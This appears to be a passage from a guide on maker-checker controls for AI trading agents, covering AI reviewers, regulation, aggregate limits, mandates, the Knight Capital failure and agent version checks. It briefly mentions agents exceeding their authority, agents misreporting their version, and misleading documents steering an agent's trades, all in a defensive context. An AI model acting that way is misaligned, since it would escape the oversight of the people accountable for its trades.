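The second checker still cuts missed errors by more than half, but this is much less than the tenfold improvement the firm may have expected.

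Some pairs of models are far more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. The makers' names and brands are a poor guide to independence, so a firm that wants an AI checker should test candidate pairs on a few hundred of its own past orders, including known mistakes, and choose the pair whose errors overlap least.

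### AI review in addition to Ben

The two sides of this argument leave room for a sensible arrangement in which an AI reviewer examines every order and can stop one, but only a person can approve it. The server's rule for a large order becomes:

```
release only if
    a person who is not one of the makers has approved this exact order
and the AI reviewer has examined it
and every objection has a written answer from that person
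```

This keeps the speed and coverage of the AI review, and a named person remains responsible. If the AI reviewer wrongly approves an order, Ben can still refuse it. If it wrongly objects to 0.4% of good orders, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' ordinary coding commands, then at 100 orders a day Ben would have to answer about two false objections a week.

Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of what each reviewer adds. The article reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

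| | AI check blocked | AI check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the AI check would have stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed. If the testers and the AI check had missed commands for unrelated reasons, the testers would have caught about 16. So people seem to have been more likely than usual to miss the commands that the AI check missed. The testers were inattentive, and human approval of that quality adds almost nothing to the AI check.

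An objection doesn't guarantee that the approver will pay attention either. In a third group of Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven excessive actions, but participants approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action but didn't recommend refusing it. This is why the rule above asks Ben for a written answer, which takes more thought than a click, though he could still give the same one-word answer every time.

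The AI reviewer may also make Ben less careful. Suppose he catches 90 of 100 wrong orders when he works alone, and the AI reviewer catches 89. If their misses are unrelated and he stays just as careful, about one wrong order gets through. If he relaxes and catches half of the orders the AI reviewer misses, between five and six get through. If he approves whatever the AI reviewer passes, 11 get through, one more than when he worked alone. The firm can discourage this by having Ben record his own decision before he sees the AI reviewer's result, then letting him change his decision. To test whether he is still reading the orders, the firm could plant errors and have the AI reviewer pass them.

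## Which trades need a second approver: regulation and advance limits

Ben can review perhaps 150 orders a day before expired ones become a nuisance, so Ana's firm has to decide which orders he sees. The firm set its $5 million threshold itself. The most relevant trading rules mostly govern what a broker's or a firm's computers must block, and they involve a second person in only a few cases, such as releasing a blocked order. For other orders, the firm can either show Ben each one or ask him to approve a set of limits in advance.

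### The American rule for brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a privately run market. Ana's fund trades through such a broker, so the rule's duties fall on the broker.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer's combined orders past a preset credit limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. Only people and accounts the broker has approved beforehand may use the systems that reach the market. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

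The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these tests. The rule doesn't mention servers, but this condition requires the tests to run on the broker's side, because the customer could alter or bypass a test that runs only in the order form.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that introduced the rule, lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer by written contract, but only if the customer is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The first broker keeps overall responsibility and can't hand over the credit and size limits.

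A person's approval can't replace the automated controls. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the views of its staff and not of the Commission, the rule covers orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a computer. Manual checks are enough only when the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the broker needs automated controls.

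The rule doesn't require a person's approval in addition to those controls, either. A broker can comply even if one trader or agent sends every order alone, as long as the orders pass the tests. Ana's firm chose to require a second approver.

### The European rule and the release of blocked orders

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. European law defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as whether, when, at what price or how much to trade, with little or no human involvement. An agent that picks a quantity and sends the order fits this definition. If Ben reviews every order, the firm can argue that a person is too closely involved for the definition to apply. Whether RTS 6 binds Ana's firm also depends on its licence, because many fund managers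 hold a different licence from investment firms.

Article 1 requires a firm to separate the tasks of its trading desks from those of supporting functions such as risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. This separates duties between departments, so it would allow Ana to send every order alone as long as people outside her desk monitored the results. If Ana and Ben both work on the trading desk, the house rule does nothing to satisfy Article 1.

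Article 15 lists the automatic tests. FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, a list of codes for the message format that brokers use, summarises two of them. Price collars block orders outside set price limits, both order by order and over a period, and maximum order values stop unusually large orders from reaching the market. A firm must also block orders that could breach its own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, it must apply those controls to each client, trader and desk as well as to the firm as a whole.

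Article 15 of RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated individual must authorise it.

This comes close to a maker and a checker, but the paragraph doesn't forbid the firm from designating the trader who wants the order sent. Ana's firm should prohibit that itself. Its OMS also needs one status for orders awaiting normal approval and another for orders that have failed a risk test. Ben approves orders above $5 million every day. If the OMS treats them as blocked orders that he releases, the firm will be routinely using a procedure meant for exceptional circumstances.

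Britain kept RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, when it left the European Union. The version on the British government's legislation site carries a notice of changes not yet applied to the text, so a British firm should check those changes before relying on the wording.

### Listed companies and Hong Kong's guidance

American companies with publicly traded shares have a broader duty under Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". If a listed company's treasury department uses an agent to invest spare cash, an approval for each trade is a specific authorisation, and a set of limits approved in advance is a general one. The statute allows either and doesn't require a second person to approve each transaction, although an auditor who examines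 the company's controls may well question the lack of a second approver.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative language models in November 2024. The commission treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses, and expects a person to check the model's output for factual accuracy before a client receives it. The circular doesn't establish a maker and a checker for orders that an agent proposes.

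### What American regulators have said about agents

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists among the risks that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms "may wish to consider" where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do. Existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker remains responsible for supervising an agent's trades, but the report doesn't specify who must approve them.

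*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later article by Ruppert of FINRA's staff, lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, and describes them as working with varying levels of human oversight. The article creates no new requirements.

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions seeking a clearer position on agents on retail brokerage platforms. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits and trade approval procedures, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They wanted written answers by 31 July.

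The elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) reported finding no public reply from the SEC by 13 August. The SEC may have answered privately or later.

Atkins has spoken about AI in more general terms. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps* quotes him as saying that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they use, and that the SEC won't dictate which models they choose. In May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026) praised how the SEC handled electronic trading in the 1990s. The SEC issued no-action letters for several years, in which staff tell a firm that they won't recommend enforcement, and then wrote a lighter set of rules for the new markets. If Atkins treats AI agents the same way, a general rule on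 who approves their trades could be years away.

American bank regulators' newest guidance on models does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and a third agency. It replaces guidance from 2011 and 2021. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC's own notice has the same exclusion. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*, the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including agents.

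Despite the exclusion, a bank is still responsible for controlling its agents. Under the same footnote, the bank's own risk management determines what controls those agents need. The guidance itself isn't enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based software, so it does not cover a bank's server that multiplies a quantity by a price. It does not cover the agent that sent the order either, but it does cover a statistical model that the agent consults, for example to estimate how far a large sale will push down the price. The bank would then have guidance for one part of the agent's decision and have to write its own policy for the rest.

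None of these rules and statements defines who the maker is when an agent proposes a trade, requires a second person to approve each order, or forbids the person who instructed the agent from approving that trade. A firm that wants those protections has to write them into its own policy and enforce them on its server.

### Two orders of $4.2 million

The $5 million threshold is itself an approval in advance, because the firm has agreed that one person may send any order up to that size. But suppose Ana sells 100,000 shares at $42.00 at 10:00 and another 100,000 at 10:20. Each order is worth $4.2 million and passes. Together they make up the same $8.4 million sale that would have needed Ben's approval as a single order.

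Ana may be avoiding Ben, or she may have decided to sell more. The server can treat both cases alike by adding up the orders that nobody else has approved and holding the one that takes the total above $5 million.

| Time | Order at $42.00 | Value | Limit on each order only | Limit on the total as well | Total without a second approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 100,000 shares | $4.2 million | Releases | Releases | $4.2 million |
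| 10:20 | 100,000 shares | $4.2 million | Releases | Holds, and Ben approves at 10:35 | $4.2 million |
| 11:00 | 15,000 shares | $630,000 | Releases | Releases | $4.83 million |
| 11:30 | 5,000 shares | $210,000 | Releases | Holds | $4.83 million |

Ben's approval at 10:35 doesn't add to the total, which counts only what one person has done alone. His screen should still show the 10:00 order, because he is in effect deciding whether the fund should sell $8.4 million of XYZ. The server has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, as it does for the parts of a split order.

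The firm also has to define what the total covers. If the server keeps a separate total for each login, Ana can sell $4.2 million by hand and another $4.2 million through the agent. A total for each person behind the orders prevents this, and the server can take the names from its list of makers. The server also needs a total for each stock in each fund across everyone's orders, or Ana and Carl could each sell $4.2 million of XYZ.

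A daily total resets overnight, so Ana can sell $4.2 million at 15:55 and the same amount at 9:35 the next morning without either order going to Ben. A total over the last five trading days would count both sales together, but it would also send more harmless orders to Ben.

This total must add sales to purchases, not subtract them. Suppose a faulty agent buys and then sells $4.2 million of a share 20 times in a day. If the server subtracts sales from purchases, the total never exceeds $4.2 million, although the agent has traded $168 million. If each trade costs 0.05% because of the gap between buying and selling prices, the fund has lost $84,000.

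A total also fails if two systems each keep their own. If the order management system and the execution management system each allow $5 million, Ana can trade $10 million without a second approver. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from its examinations of brokers, criticises firms that relied on several control systems without considering them together.

### Approving a mandate

A strict total sends Ben many orders that aren't worth his time. Suppose the agent keeps the firm's funds close to their target holdings by sending 400 orders a day of $210,000 each. After 23 orders it has traded $4.83 million, and the next order would take it above $5 million. The other 377 would wait for Ben, who can review at most 210.

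The firm can instead let two people approve a mandate, which is a set of limits within which the agent may trade without further approval. A tolerance band covers one decision, such as the sale of XYZ, whereas a mandate covers orders that nobody has thought of yet. For this agent it could look like this:

```
mandate       M-17
agent         trading-agent-7, version 12
accounts      FUND-A to FUND-F
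instruments   the 120 shares on list L-3
each order    at most $500,000
each share    at most $3,000,000 a day
all orders    at most $90,000,000 a day
price         within 0.5% of the last trade
expires       Friday 16:00
proposed by   ana
approved by   ben
```

Ana proposes the mandate and Ben approves it, under the same rules as for an order. The digest has to cover the names of the 120 shares, not just the label "L-3", or somebody could add a small, thinly traded company to the list after Ben had approved it. The server then checks each order from the agent against every line of the mandate and adds the order's value to the totals.

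The $3 million limit stops the agent from spending its whole daily allowance on one company's shares. Without it, a mistake about a single company could lead to $90 million of purchases, and the server would release them all because each order was small.

Article 8 of RTS 6 similarly requires an investment firm to set limits before it starts using a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of markets it uses. The article doesn't require two people to set the limits, so Ana's firm would be adding that requirement.

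Each order under the mandate should carry the number M-17 in its record, with the approver field left empty. If the server writes Ben's name there, an auditor will believe Ben examined 400 orders a day, when he examined one set of limits on Monday. The nightly search for large orders without an approval also needs to check for small orders that fall outside their mandate.

### Where a second person is still needed

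How well a mandate works depends on the rules for overriding it. An order outside the limits, a change to the limits, or a change to the agent can each defeat it.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| An order inside the mandate | Nobody; the server tests it |
| An order outside the mandate that passes the risk tests | Ben, or another checker who isn't a maker |
| An order that a risk test has blocked | The risk department and a designated individual |
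| A higher limit, a new share or a later expiry | A proposer and a different approver |
| A lower limit, or stopping the agent | Any authorised person alone |
| New instructions, a new model or a new tool for the agent | A proposer and a different approver, who also checks what is running |

Ana's sale of 200,000 XYZ is too large for the mandate, so it goes to Ben under the ordinary rule. The daily limit for each share prevents the agent from bringing the order inside the mandate by splitting it. After $3 million of XYZ, the remaining parts wait. If Ben approves the same kind of exception every day, the firm should ask him and Ana to change the mandate, because he will stop reading the requests if they are always the same.

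Changes to limits need at least as much care as large orders, because someone who can raise the daily total from $90 million to $900 million alone can trade up to the new limit without requesting an exception. Traders at Citigroup changed a limit on automatic quotes hundreds of times without the approval that the firm's procedure required. FINRA has found brokers that didn't require prior approval for changes to credit or capital limits during the day, and others that didn't ensure temporary limits returned to their old values. It recommends a process for requesting, approving and recording each temporary increase.

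The server can make the return automatic by storing each increase separately with its own expiry:

```
limit in force = standing limit + approved increases that have not expired
```

If Ben approves an extra $20 million until 16:00 today, the limit goes back to $90 million at 16:00 without anyone having to remember.

Lowering a limit should not need a second approver. If Carl sees the agent buying the wrong share, he should be able to stop it at once without looking for a colleague. A mistaken stop delays some trades, while waiting for a second approval could give a faulty agent several more minutes to trade. Restarting the agent should need two people, because by then there is time to find out what went wrong.

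### Knight Capital and changes to the software

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty change to its software. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was preparing its order router, the program that sends orders to the markets, for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. That server still contained the code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

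When orders with this setting arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders because years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling about 397 million shares.

That is about 100 shares per trade. An order that size reaches $5 million only if each share costs $50,000, so a rule sending large orders to a second approver would have been almost useless. The trades built up in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At that average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic limit on the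 total would have stopped it almost immediately, even though nobody yet knew what was wrong.

The SEC also found that no second technician at Knight reviewed the installation and that no written procedure required such a review. A second person's approval of the new code alone might not have helped, because the technician's mistake was in copying it. The reviewer would have had to check what was running on all eight servers. Comparing a digest of the code on each server would have shown that one differed from the other seven.

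Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had worked, and those servers then began running the old function too. Stopping the router would have been safer than changing it, which is another reason to let one person stop an agent but require two to change it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

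An agent's behaviour can change without a change to its code. Suppose Dana edits its instructions to lower the maximum share of a fund that any one company may make up from 5% to 4%. The agent will start selling shares across six funds the same day. Every order may fit within the mandate, but Ben approved those limits for an agent that would not have sold any shares.

The mandate therefore names version 12 of the agent. That version should include a digest of its instructions, model, tools and settings, and the server should refuse the agent's orders if the running version's digest differs. The digest has to come from the system that installs the agent, because an agent with faulty instructions could report the wrong version. When Dana proposes version 13, someone else reviews the change, compares the installed version with the approved one, and decides with Ana and Ben whether the old limits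 still make sense.

This method can't detect every change. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the firm should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one and repeat its tests regularly where it doesn't. The agent also reads new documents and prices every day, and a misleading document can change its trades as much as a new instruction would. The firm can't have a second person approve everything the agent reads, so it still needs the limits.

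RTS 6 covers part of this. Article 5 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the first use or a substantial update of a trading algorithm. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live systems beforehand. Neither article requires this person to be someone other than the author of the change, so the firm has to check that the two names differ here as well.

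### Choosing between single approvals and mandates

Fast trading rules out an approval for each order. An agent that sends one order a second sends 23,400 in a trading day of six and a half hours. At two minutes each, those orders would take 780 hours to review, a full day's work for about 111 people in Ben's position. Even with that many checkers, a price that lasted one second would be gone before any of them finished reading. A firm that wants to trade this way has to use a mandate.

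A mandate doesn't remove the risk of a bad trade. It moves the decision about how much to risk into the limits, and a rough calculation shows what Ben accepts when he approves them:

```
possible loss = daily total × loss on each dollar traded
```

Suppose the agent misreads its data and spends its whole allowance on shares that the funds shouldn't own. It pays up to 0.5% too much, and the shares fall by 2% before somebody closes the positions. Under M-17, the loss is $90 million × 2.5%, or $2.25 million. If the firm is willing to lose only $200,000 in a day to such an error, the daily total can be at most $8 million, which allows 38 of the agent's 400 orders. On a day when prices fall by 10%, the firm could lose $840,000 even under the smaller mandate.

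The firm can accept a larger possible loss, let the agent trade less, or have somebody watch the agent so that positions stay open for a shorter time. Making the limits more detailed doesn't remove the need to choose. Ben should see the figures when he approves the mandate, because "at most $90,000,000 a day" may sound harmless to someone who knows that each order is worth $210,000.

When Ben reviews a single order, he also checks things that no limit tests, such as whether investors are really withdrawing money. Under the mandate, the server would release a sale in small parts even if the report behind it were false. But Ben has all Monday morning to think about one mandate, and the server will apply it as strictly to the 400th order as to the first.

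Limits tend to rise over time because traders complain only when a limit stops a good trade, not when it is too high. A mandate with no expiry can end up far larger than the agent needs. When M-17 expires on Friday, the server could show Ben the agent's largest daily total from the past month next to the limit. If the agent never traded more than $60 million in a day, Ben can ask Ana why the next mandate should allow $90 million.

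Ana's firm can cover the agent's small, frequent adjustments with a mandate and have Ben approve the $8.4 million XYZ sale. Orders in between are harder. A $2 million order in a company whose shares rarely trade is well below the threshold, but it could move the price more than the XYZ sale would. The firm can catch such orders by adding a second threshold, set as a percentage of the stock's usual daily trading volume. If the limit is 5% and the company's shares normally trade $10 million a day, any order above $500,000 goes to Ben.
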